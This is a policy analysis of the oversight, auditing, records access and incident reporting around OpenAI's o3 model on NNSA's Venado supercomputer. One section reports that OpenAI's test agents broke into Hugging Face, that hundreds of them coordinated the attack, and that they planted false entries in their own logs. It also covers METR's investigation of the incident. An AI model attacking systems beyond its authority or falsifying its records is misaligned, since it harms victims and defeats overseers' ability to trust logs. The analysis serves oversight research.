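GAO's recent work on NNSA is detailed and often critical, but it has hardly covered AI. In July 2026, GAO reviewed NNSA's 20-year plan for science facilities, which ranks 46 investments (GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026)). GAO staff interviewed people at Los Alamos and Sandia during visits there, and those people mentioned AI as one of the fields in which new technology might change NNSA's priorities for its facilities. GAO recommended that NNSA keep the plan up to date and finish working out what staff and equipment it needs. NNSA has promised to do the first by the end of 2026 and the second by the end of 2027.

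GAO is good at measuring cost overruns on large projects. Its February 2026 review, *Nuclear Security Enterprise*, examined 28 construction projects, each expected to cost at least $100 million, and found that combined overruns had grown from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion in about two years. GAO could calculate the overruns because NNSA had approved a cost and schedule for each project under way. The model on Venado costs far too little to qualify for such a review. NNSA has also never published a target for how often the model should be right, so an auditor would first have to ask whether one exists.

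According to GAO's October 2026 staffing report, *National Nuclear Security Administration*, NNSA's federal workforce peaked at 1,991 early in fiscal 2025 and had fallen by 236, or 11.9 percent, by the second quarter of fiscal 2026. These employees oversee about 70,000 contractor personnel. If the number of contractor personnel held steady, the ratio rose from about 35 per federal employee (70,000 ÷ 1,991) to about 40 (70,000 ÷ 1,755).

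The ratio is only a rough guide, because many federal employees never supervise a laboratory and a few people who understand language models could do more good than 200 who don't. The timing is more informative, because NNSA hired very few people between January and December 2025, the same months in which the model arrived, moved to a classified network and attracted heavy demand. NNSA therefore had little chance to recruit anyone to oversee it. The losses included nuclear engineers, who might check the model's physics, and contract specialists, who might check its terms of use. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that GAO also found NNSA had reduced its oversight of how sites protect nuclear material.

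### A supplier that nobody may be checking

GAO examined the weapons laboratories' computers more directly in a 2022 cybersecurity review that covered systems used for weapons design. FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration* describes the findings. NNSA requires its contractors to oversee their subcontractors' cybersecurity, but three of the seven contractors GAO asked did not believe their contracts made them responsible for this. GAO concluded that NNSA had little assurance that subcontractors were protecting sensitive information.

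Oversight of an AI company could have the same gap. Suppose Triad, which manages Los Alamos, signed the agreement with OpenAI. NNSA might assume that Triad was checking how OpenAI builds and protects its models, while Triad might assume that NNSA had done so when it approved the deployment. If NNSA signed instead, each could still assume that the other was checking. The comparison isn't exact, because GAO was worried about secrets on subcontractors' own computers, and OpenAI can't see what scientists type into Venado. The risk with a model is that a fault or a deliberate change made at the company would enter the laboratory inside the weights.

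It isn't clear whether NNSA has carried out GAO's 2022 recommendations. DOE must tell Congress each year which GAO and inspector general recommendations remain open, so any from 2022 that NNSA hasn't finished should appear in DOE's *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting*. More recent evidence suggests the underlying problem has persisted, at least in the wider department. KPMG reported in 2026 that contracts lacked up-to-date standard terms for prime contractors and subcontractors, and that the department had no complete inventory of its information systems.

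In January 2026, the inspector general also found that the department had no accurate inventory of its critical software and did not always assess the companies it bought technology from (DOE Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed to Address the Department of Energy's Exposure to Information Technology* (2026)). This audit's subject comes closest to the purchase of an AI model, but the auditors worked from September 2022 to March 2025, and o3 did not arrive until that May.

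### Whether a secret audit might exist

There is fairly good evidence that the inspector general did not finish an audit of the model in the six months to March 2026. The office's semiannual report lists every audit and inspection by title, and none of the titles mentions AI. They cover subjects such as contractors' expenses, energy rebates in Georgia and the laboratories' handling of subcontracts. The office also states that it issued no undisclosed audit or inspection reports in that period. However, it also issued 30 cybersecurity notices, six of them to NNSA, and published only the totals.

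The evidence is weaker for the months since then. An audit could be under way now. The supply chain audit took more than three years from start to publication, so the public might not yet have heard about an audit that began even on the day the weights arrived. GAO may also have covered the model in a classified report on another subject. It usually lists the titles of its restricted reports, but a title about stockpile stewardship wouldn't reveal that one chapter dealt with o3.

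Supporters of existing oversight can therefore correctly say that nobody has shown the auditors to be absent. But they can't cite a public audit that supports their view, and existing audits don't assess whether the model's answers are right, which is the most important question.

### What an audit would test

In 2021, GAO published an AI accountability framework that gives auditors questions to ask and evidence to look for on governance, data, performance and monitoring. GAO wrote it for any federal AI system, and most of it would apply to Venado without much trouble.

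Under governance, auditors would ask who approved the model for weapons work, what that person expected it to do and who can switch it off. They would want to see at least one use that was rejected in OpenAI's promised review. They would also read the OpenAI agreement alongside the management contract to see whether either makes anyone responsible for checking the supplier.

The questions about data would be harder to answer, because OpenAI trained the model and may not want to disclose what it used. Auditors could still find out whether the laboratories trained it further on old nuclear test records. They could also use two accounts with different permissions to test, in an afternoon, whether the model reveals facts to someone who has no need to know them.

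To assess monitoring after launch, auditors would ask whether anyone repeats the original tests when the model changes, whether scientists have a place to report wrong answers, and whether the list of approved tasks has grown. They could also pick a few finished weapons studies and try to trace which parts came from the model. If nobody at the laboratory could do this, that would count as an audit finding.

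Auditing the model's performance would take the most work. Auditors would need a random sample of answers that scientists had relied on, and qualified people to check each one without using the model. If the checkers found no errors in 100 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. To lower that limit to 1 percent, they would need about 300 answers without a mistake. At a day per answer, that is more than a year's work for one weapons physicist, and neither GAO nor the inspector general is likely to have one to spare. They could borrow physicists from Los Alamos and Livermore, who already review each other's warhead assessments. A Livermore team could recheck answers that Los Alamos had used, provided its members did so without using their own accounts on Venado.

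## What outside researchers can obtain

Researchers outside the government, like anyone else, can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sue if the agency refuses. They can't subpoena a laboratory or attend a closed briefing. The most useful document to request is probably the agreement that put OpenAI's model on Venado, which nobody seems to have published. It might show who signed the deal, what it cost, who may change the model and who has to test it.

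### Who owns the agreement

FOIA covers agency records, and Triad, the company that manages Los Alamos, is not an agency. DOE has partly closed this gap by regulation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public inspection in an electronic format and policy on contractor records* (2022), DOE will release a contractor's records on request if the management contract makes them government property and no exemption applies, even when the only copy is in the contractor's files. The copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces regulations, includes an exception for records with commercially valuable data, which DOE releases only if the government already has them.

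DOE's standard contract clause, *Access to and ownership of records* (2024), makes most records a laboratory produces government property. A scientist's test results for o3 and a log of its wrong answers would both qualify, though they might be classified. But the clause leaves some records with the contractor, including most records of its own purchases, so whether a requester can get the o3 agreement depends on what kind of agreement it is, which the public doesn't know.

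| If the agreement is | Likely owner | Prospects for a requester |
|---|---|---|
| A contract that NNSA or DOE signed | The government | Good, apart from the exempt parts |
| A purchase by Triad | Triad, except for some accounting records | Poor, unless NNSA has a copy |
| A joint research agreement between Triad and OpenAI | The government for most of the text, Triad for protected information and licensing terms | Mixed |
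| A general partnership letter | Probably the government, since none of the exceptions clearly fits | Fair |

Federal law also lets an agency withhold, for up to five years, commercially valuable results of joint research done under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). If Los Alamos and OpenAI measured o3's accuracy under a CRADA, the government could withhold the results until about 2030, even if they contained no weapons information.

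The clause also lets the government inspect and copy every record the contractor holds, including those the contractor owns. This helps auditors more than journalists, because the Supreme Court held in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) that a private organization's records don't become agency records until the agency obtains them, even if it already has the right to do so. If NNSA obtained a copy of the OpenAI contract from Triad, that copy would probably become an agency record, which gives officials who don't want to release it a mild incentive not to request one.

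A careful requester would therefore ask NNSA for both the contract and the approval to run the model on a classified network. A federal official presumably gave that approval, so it would be a federal record from the start, regardless of who signed the deal with OpenAI.

### What officials may black out

If NNSA finds the agreement and accepts that it is an agency record, three of FOIA's nine exemptions are likely to matter.

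Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute, such as the Atomic Energy Act, protects. In court, a requester can challenge the use of Exemption 1 by arguing that an official classified something without good reason. Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act needs no such decision, so the argument is mostly about whether the text fits the definition. The Act also protects some unclassified details about security at nuclear sites, so officials could cite it to withhold a description of who can log in to Venado and how.

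Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, an agency can withhold such information roughly whenever the company normally keeps it private, without showing that release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. DOE's FOIA rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 1004-Freedom of Information*, have a section on handling private businesses' information, and agencies generally let a company object before they release its documents. OpenAI would probably object to releasing the price and any technical description of the special guardrails.

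Officials must still release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The researcher would more likely get a heavily redacted document than nothing, and the dates, signatures and section headings might remain readable.

An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. Official announcements make this response harder to defend. It would be a weak answer to a request for the Los Alamos agreement, because NNSA has announced the deployment. It would be much stronger against a request for records of a commercial model on El Capitan, which nobody has officially acknowledged, or for reports of a particular AI failure.

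### Appeals and delays

A federal agency has 20 working days to answer a Freedom of Information Act request and often takes far longer. The journalist Joseph Cox asked the Pentagon for paperwork on an AI contract after the Navy told him the Pentagon should have it. The public log of his request, *OSD/JS on Scale AI HQ08452290064*, shows it still awaiting a response after its January 7, 2025 due date, with completion estimated for April.

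If DOE or NNSA refuses a request, the requester can appeal to DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals. That office can order a better search or reject a weak claim of commercial secrecy. But for classified passages, it relies on the department's senior classification officials, so the people who manage the classification system review whether their own staff applied it correctly.

The remaining option is to sue. Judges can read the disputed pages in private, but they rarely overrule officials on national security. Suing can still help in practice because a court can set deadlines, and the agency normally has to list what it is withholding and why.

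### The Pentagon contracts

The best recent example of what a lawsuit can achieve is a suit by The Intercept, a news site, over the Defense Department's deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the suit, which the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped with, had produced more than 400 pages. Reporters often wait years for less, but this article appeared about 14 months after the companies signed the original contracts in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI had signed a later contract, for the military's classified networks, a little over six months before the article appeared.

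The documents contain terms that an overseer of Venado would want to read. All four agreements provide for sharing information in both directions. According to a passage of the article that the AI Now Institute reproduced, the companies also agreed to forecast risks and hold exercises on possible threats, including risks from their own future models. If the Venado agreement has a similar term, OpenAI might have to warn the laboratories about a new kind of fault before their physicists find it.

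Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of laws or regulations. If she is right, withholding a contract can also keep those rules from outside researchers.

The Pentagon heavily redacted many of the pages. An earlier OpenAI document has a readable section on testing and refining special models for national security, which includes the phrase "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI's contract for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts.

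Even the readable section was disputed. The request was for final contracts only, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document containing the controversial phrase was the signed version. Hours later, after contacting OpenAI, Biddle was told to disregard that answer, and the lawyer eventually wrote that it wasn't the final version. OpenAI maintains that it rejected the wording. The Pentagon didn't promptly supply the correct document, so the public could see the wording the Pentagon had wanted but not the final agreement.

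These Defense Department contracts don't show what OpenAI agreed to with NNSA or Los Alamos. The same method would probably work less well against DOE. The Pentagon signed its contracts directly, so the question of whether a laboratory contractor owned the records didn't arise. Its contracts also mostly concern subjects outside the Atomic Energy Act, whereas an attachment listing weapons tasks for o3 could contain a lot of Restricted Data.

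The main text of an AI contract mostly covers payment, delivery, liability and usage rights, and very little of it describes a warhead. If NNSA signed the Venado agreement or has a copy, a determined requester with a lawyer has a reasonable chance of getting a redacted version. If Congress gives NNSA "other transaction" authority, the agency could sign such deals itself, but the Defense Department's version of that authority lets officials withhold proposals and business plans for five years.

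### The refusal on the testing framework

A second lawsuit, over the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release, has gone much worse for the requester. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments on September 1, less than a month after filing its request. The defendants first released 132 pages, but according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), these disclosed very little. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework and a few related records.

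On October 30 the government withheld all of those. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government did so despite a September agreement with the nonprofit. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article by the small news site Bot Mutiny based on the government's letter, reports that officials found 30 records totaling 60 pages and decided they couldn't release any part of them. The framework itself takes up seven pages, and another seven are a draft executive order, which the government cited as the record on its legal authority. The other 46 are messages that identify "trusted partners" with early access to a model.

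The government invoked Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, along with Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations and legal advice. Its Exemption 3 claim relied on a 2015 cybersecurity law, so officials didn't need the Atomic Energy Act to withhold an AI policy. No court appeared to have ruled on these claims by early November.

This is fairly strong evidence that the current administration will withhold an entire AI safety policy when asked for it. It is weaker evidence about Los Alamos, because DOE was not a defendant and because a seven-page policy, unlike a contract, may have no routine clauses that officials can release without much thought. The Pentagon's release and the White House's refusal came less than two months apart, so practice evidently varies between offices.

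Protect Democracy still learned a little from the refusal. The government's list gives the framework's title, length and date, July 31, 2026. A similar list for Venado might show that a safety test report exists, along with its date and length. An auditor or a member of Congress could then ask for it by name.

### Proposing that a secret be declassified

Anyone who believes some Restricted Data shouldn't be classified may also propose in writing that DOE declassify it. The proposal must describe the information but need not give a reason, according to the rule text in LegalFix's *What is the method to request the declassification of RD*. A senior DOE official considers the proposals, and DOE consults the Defense Department when they concern Formerly Restricted Data. The procedure has existed since the 1990s, and DOE kept it when it revised its rules in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification*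 (2018).

DOE doesn't appear to publish how many declassification proposals it receives from the public or how many it accepts. In an older version of the rule, DOE promised a yearly report to anyone who asked for it, just before the section *Ongoing call for declassification proposals* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). That report would have been a natural place to look for a success rate.

A proposal to declassify information may give sympathetic officials something to act on, but it seems to have little force when they are unsympathetic. In the best-known recent case, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, asked DOE in 2018 to declassify the size of the US warhead stockpile, a figure the government had released for earlier years. DOE refused in April 2019. The Biden administration changed the policy and published the figures in October 2021. The largest release of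 nuclear secrets since the Cold War also began with a senior official, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, who started an openness initiative in 1993 and disclosed 204 previously secret nuclear tests.

For AI, the procedure might be more useful for finding out what is classified. A researcher could propose declassifying the number of people with accounts on Venado. If DOE answered that the number had never been classified, the researcher could request it under FOIA, and officials would have a harder time calling it a weapons secret. The current rule in the Code of Federal Regulations also lets anyone ask DOE's Office of Classification about its policies. One good question would be whether a language model's output can be Restricted Data before any human reads it.

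### What an environmental review shows about computing

Some of the best public information about computing at Los Alamos comes from environmental review, which covers subjects such as water, power and wildlife. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the effects of major projects and consult the public. NNSA's *Final Site-Wide Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) covers the laboratory's operations through about 2038 and is the first such review in 18 years.

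NNSA published its draft on January 10, 2025, and Los Alamos announced its partnership with OpenAI 20 days later. Residents could therefore have asked about the partnership at the public hearings in February or in written comments until April 10, an opportunity that people living near a classified program rarely get.

The review compares continuing current operations with two larger plans, one to modernize the site and one to expand it. The expansion includes another supercomputing complex.

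| | Average, 2017–2023 | Current operations and approved projects | Modernization | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, million gallons a year | 271.5 | 294 | 306 | 504 |
| Average annual peak power, megawatts | 70 | 86.7 | 92 | 110 |

NNSA attributes the growth in water and electricity use mainly to cooling the expanded supercomputing facility and running a new x-ray laser. Expansion would use 198 million gallons more water a year than modernization. In its busiest month, the site could need 171 megawatts, more than the 116 it can import now, though NNSA plans to raise that limit to 200. NNSA chose the full expansion in its *Record of Decision for the Site-Wide Environmental Impact Statement* (2026).

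Journalists quickly used these figures. High Country News' *Nukes and AI require 1.4 million gallons of water a day* linked them to plans for a building dedicated to AI supercomputers. In May 2026, a laboratory executive told the county council that AI, supercomputers and weapons modernization were sharply increasing demand for power and that the laboratory wanted a third power line into the region (ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos lab faces increasing electric power demands amid AI growth* (2026)).

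The review gives outsiders a fair idea of how much computing the laboratory plans to install. But they can't separate the supercomputers' share from the laser's in the summary figures, or the electricity for language models from the electricity for weapons simulations. Replacing o3 with a model that makes half as many mistakes might not change the laboratory's water use.

The forecasts are also closer to upper limits than to predictions. In the late 1990s, the Department of Energy reviewed an earlier computing building at Los Alamos and published its planned computing speed, staff of about 300 and expected water use of 63 million gallons a year. The building used about 19 million gallons a year in its early years. The review shows that the department was once willing to publish the speed of a weapons computer before building it.

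Future environmental reviews may be less informative than the one for Los Alamos. DOE rescinded most of its environmental review regulations in June 2025, and the replacement procedures limit a review of this kind to 300 pages before appendices. NNSA prepares its cost, schedule and technical analyses separately, and it put the Los Alamos review's sabotage analysis in a classified appendix. The Los Alamos Study Group's *NNSA releases final LANL Site-Wide Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) argued that the review was already out of date because it omitted a recent doubling of plutonium pit requirements.

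### Contract databases, newsletters and local lawsuits

Federal procurement databases can reveal a supplier that nobody has announced. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson describes finding a $3.5 million contract there that the press had missed. Reading the entry required a government login, and he reports that someone had inserted false subcontract records into the database. False subcontract records are a particular problem for Los Alamos, because a purchase by Triad would appear, if at all, as a subcontract. Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* also describes how the Pentagon deleted records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts and later cited national security exceptions in procurement rules.

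The laboratories' technical publications are more dependable than their press releases, and occasionally more candid. Los Alamos National Laboratory's newsletter *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (June 2026) says that the new Mission supercomputer will support AI-assisted work on the design, assessment and certification of the stockpile. Certification is the formal judgment that a weapon will work as intended, so this use goes well beyond the plutonium-aging example in the Venado announcement. "AI" here could still mean specialized programs that the laboratory built itself, with no commercial language model involved.

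Local groups use documents like these to apply pressure and sometimes to win court orders. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Final Los Alamos Lab Site-Wide Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) criticized the expansion on the day NNSA released its plan. In 2024, Nuclear Watch, Tri-Valley CAREs and others won a ruling that DOE and NNSA had broken environmental law in planning pit production at two sites. In a January 2025 settlement, NNSA agreed to carry out a nationwide review with public hearings. Nuclear Watch has also sued for NNSA's full yearly evaluations of its laboratory contractors, which affect how much the contractors earn. A future evaluation could include criticism of how Triad manages AI. None of these cases was about AI, but the groups already know which office to write to and how long to wait before suing.

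### What these routes can answer

Questions about scope are the easiest for outside researchers to answer. A patient researcher can learn which machines NNSA is buying, roughly how much power they will use and what broad weapons work they will support. A redacted contract might also show the price and the model's version. The number of users is harder to find because FOIA covers only existing records and doesn't require an agency to count anything, though an invoice that charges by the account might include it. A list of weapons tasks will probably remain secret, but its date or length might be released.

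Outside researchers may be able to obtain the rules on safeguards. The contract might require testing or oblige OpenAI to report faults, and a federal approval might identify the office that accepted the risk. Test results on weapons problems, however, would probably be Restricted Data. A researcher who won every realistic request and appeal might be able to prove that NNSA required a test and when an official signed the result, but still not know how often the model was wrong.

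## Whether a failure of the AI would come to light

Auditors, committees and reporters can ask about an AI failure only if somebody notices it. Suppose a Los Alamos physicist asks o3 to summarize old tests of a plastic part, and the summary gives the wrong temperature at which the plastic starts to soften. She uses the figure in a calculation, the result looks reasonable, and a colleague builds on it. The error causes no injury or leak that would draw attention to it.

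Other incidents could matter in weapons research. A model could show weapon data to someone with no need to know it. An AI agent, a model that carries out a series of steps by itself, could do something nobody authorized. The supplier's software could contain a security flaw. Nobody has publicly reported any of these on Venado. DOE designed its reporting systems mainly for accidents and leaks, so they would probably miss the physicist's mistake.

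### A wrong answer that someone relied on

The physicist might catch the error herself, or a reviewer at Livermore might notice that her result disagrees with a conventional code. If neither does, the error may go unnoticed until it affects hardware. NNSA takes some weapons out of the stockpile each year to dismantle and test them, and the laboratories open a "significant finding investigation" when something looks wrong. The investigators might learn that the part softens sooner than predicted. They could attribute the error to the model only if the physicist had recorded that her figure came from its summary.

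Some errors would not show up even then. If the model makes a good part look doubtful, NNSA may replace it unnecessarily, and the working replacement would not reveal the mistake.

Even if somebody catches the error, the laboratory may not have to tell anyone outside. The Department of Energy's order *DOE O 232.2A* (2017) governs occurrence reporting, the department's main system for safety problems. The department has described the system as giving its sites timely notice of events that could affect health, the environment, national security, the working of its facilities or its own reputation. EFCOG, an association of the department's contractors, reproduces an older version of the order in its *Recurring Event & Conditions Criteria Worksheet*. That version also mentions harm to "the DOE mission", which a bad figure in a warhead study could well cause.

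However, under that definition an event counts as an occurrence only if it meets specific criteria or analysis shows that it keeps recurring. At Berkeley Lab, a DOE science laboratory in California, staff check events against the criteria and notify the department only of those that qualify. The criteria mostly cover events such as injuries, fires, spills and failed safety equipment. Under them, managers have also been able to report an event that fits no other heading if other sites ought to know about it. An AI error that caused no injury or leak would therefore probably go unreported unless a manager chose to report it.

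DOE's nuclear safety rule requires a contractor to notify the department when it discovers that the safety analysis for a nuclear facility may be inadequate. This would cover the hazard summary that worries Tri-Valley CAREs, if the summary had been used in the analysis. The public would be most likely to hear about this kind of AI error, because inspectors from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency, have for years published short reports on Los Alamos and other sites. But a report could describe the missing hazard without mentioning that a model wrote the summary.

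DOE's overhaul of its directives may also have changed these rules. According to Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, the occurrence reporting order was removed from that laboratory's contract on August 18, 2026. Fermilab studies particle physics, so its contract doesn't show what Los Alamos must do, and DOE may have moved the reporting duty into another order.

One of the Department of Energy's new orders, *DOE Corporate Operating Experience Program* (2026), might help. It sets up a way for sites to share lessons from their work, which "can be found in all disciplines". A warning that o3 confuses two similar plastics would qualify, but someone at the site where the mistake happened would still have to write it up.

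### Weapon data shown to the wrong person

Venado serves three laboratories whose scientists don't all have the same need to know. A computer can block a user from opening a file, but if the laboratories trained o3 further on weapon data, that block would not reliably stop the model from repeating what it had learned from the file. The user who reads the answer is the person most likely to notice, but a Sandia engineer may not realize that a detail is restricted to certain Livermore staff.

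If she does recognize it, the reporting rules are much clearer than those for a wrong answer. The Department of Energy calls such an event an "incident of security concern". *Incidents of Security Concern* (2023), the department's guide for headquarters staff, explains that officials categorize each incident and enter the more serious ones in a tracking system, each with its own number. They then consider whether to assess the damage and whether to notify Congress of a significant loss. Even a suspected compromise can require these steps if it involves one of four especially sensitive kinds of weapon data.

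Congress would probably not hear about a leak between two people with clearances. The law on notifying Congress lets the Secretary of Energy decide whether a loss is significant, and the Secretary could reasonably conclude that a paragraph seen by one cleared engineer is not significant.

An AI failure that is partly a safety problem and partly a leak may also be split between two systems, with different staff seeing each part. *Note regarding Document 4.3*, an old notice from Lawrence Livermore, records that a revision cut the criteria for safety occurrences from 129 to 69 and removed security incidents from them.

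DOE also rewrote its security rules in August 2026. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program Management Operations* (2024) had covered incidents of security concern. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026) replaced eight security orders, apparently including that one, with a single order that gives sites more freedom in how they manage risk. A contractor's existing obligations continue until its contract is formally changed, so the rules at Los Alamos depend on whether Triad's contract has been updated. Under the new order, only federal officials can accept security risks. If Triad wanted to keep using a model that sometimes revealed too much, a government employee would have to accept that risk, presumably in writing.

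The public occasionally learns about a leak. In 2006 police searching a trailer for drugs found classified documents from Los Alamos, and the following year DOE proposed $3.3 million in penalties against the laboratory's former and current contractors. The new order still allows civil penalties, but police would not come across a leak between two users of a closed computer.

### An agent that exceeds its instructions

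Scientists appear to use o3 mostly by typing questions, which limits what it can do without them, but newer models often work as agents. An agent on a closed network might open a folder it had no reason to open or overwrite a file that other people's simulations depend on, though it couldn't attack an outside website. The laboratory would have to treat opening the folder as a possible security incident, but the overwritten file could look like the result of an ordinary software bug, and someone might restore it from a backup without asking what had changed it.

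A case from July 2026 suggests how hard it can be to notice such actions. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the startup whose breach Democratic senators cited in their August letter. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the compromise to July 11 to 13. OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own systems until July 19, although it was running the agents and had their records.

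Hugging Face, the victim, went public first, announcing on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask about the attack. On July 20 OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face passwords and keys its investigation had found. Hugging Face answered that it had already cancelled them. OpenAI realized that the two companies were investigating the same break-in, and made this public the next day. The companies' first accounts differed on how the agents got in.

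OpenAI also allowed an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They read about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR published its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on August 26. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it valued at roughly $400,000.

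OpenAI kept a good deal of control over the investigation. It agreed with METR on seven questions, which did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went or whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing choices.

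The arrangement still produced far more information than a company statement would have. OpenAI first offered the investigators two days, then invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. In roughly 7 percent of the records they evaluated, they also found small false entries that the agents had made as experiments. This is worrying for any laboratory that plans to reconstruct an agent's actions from its logs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry should also examine whether training caused the behavior, which could take weeks or months.

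The victim of a similar attack on Venado would probably be another team at the same laboratories, not an outside company like Hugging Face, and that team couldn't post about the attack online. NNSA could bring in investigators with clearances, but no law appears to require it to do so for an AI incident. A natural choice might be the Office of Enterprise Assessments, which the Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Program* (2026) describes as independent of the department's line managers. The office would need people who can interpret an agent's records, and METR's investigators had so many records to read that they relied heavily on AI to analyze them.

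### A flaw in the supplier's software

OpenAI, one of its other customers or an outside security researcher would probably find a flaw in the company's software before the laboratories did. Whether OpenAI then has to warn NNSA depends on their unpublished agreement. NNSA's chief information officer has complained about learning of vendors' problems from the news.

In October, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed requiring such warnings for the Defense Department (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The proposal would cover companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million with the department, subject to some other conditions. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. They would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying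 behavior by a model within seven days of discovering that the issue was material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that what they had told the department was still accurate and complete.

If OpenAI met those conditions, the Pentagon might learn of a fault that also affected the copy on Venado. But the companies would report to the Pentagon, so NNSA would still depend on it to pass the warning along.

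Flaws in the government's classified systems rarely become public, and when they do the account may be unreliable. WGAU's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes how Anthropic and US intelligence agencies used Anthropic's Mythos model to test secure government systems. At a banking committee hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to the general who leads the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command.

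Twelve days later, an anonymous official gave the Associated Press a narrower account. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The agency and Anthropic declined to comment, so the public couldn't tell which account was more accurate or whether the tests included any of DOE's computers.

There are good reasons to keep a list of vulnerabilities in classified systems secret, but the secrecy meant that the public first learned of the tests from a senator's one-sentence summary. Outsiders can challenge METR's report because it explains what its investigators read and what they couldn't check, whereas for Mythos they have only two incompatible remarks.

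### What developers must report by law

Some governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request, but from 2027 the office must produce an anonymized summary every year.

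Very little of what might go wrong on Venado would meet the law's definition of an incident. The definition covers events such as injuries or deaths after a model escapes control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A wrong figure for a plastic part is none of these. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

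New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. After Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, the legislature rewrote much of it to resemble California's law. The shorter deadline would matter if OpenAI's weights were stolen and someone got hurt as a result, but it would make little difference if the AI made a mistake in a weapons calculation.

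The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Such incidents include deaths, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, which evidently covers o3's work on Venado. A lawyer could argue that the duty still applies to the underlying model, because OpenAI also sells it to ordinary customers in Europe. Even if that argument succeeded, an error in New Mexico that caused no such harm wouldn't meet the definition of a serious incident.

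All of these duties also depend on the developer learning of the incident. OpenAI can't see what happens on Venado, so it might never discover an incident that California would require it to report within 15 days. The laboratories could tell OpenAI's cleared researchers, but those researchers couldn't repeat classified details to colleagues or to an emergency office in California.

A physicist who can't show OpenAI a classified error could sometimes write an unclassified question that produces the same mistake. If o3 mixes up two plastics in a warhead, it may also mix them up in a car bumper. OpenAI could then study the bumper question, fix the fault and warn its other customers. This would work better for errors in general science than for errors that appear only with secret data. Writing the question would also take the physicist's time, and no published rule appears to require it.

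### The Pentagon's proposed incident program

Section 1501 of the House's fiscal 2027 NDAA would have the Defense Department collect, track and analyze reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. This is the closest thing to a reporting system designed for the physicist's mistake, but the bill doesn't cover her. The House Armed Services Committee published the subcommittee's version in May 2026.

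That version defines an incident as an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- materially degrades performance or reliability in real use or a realistic test;
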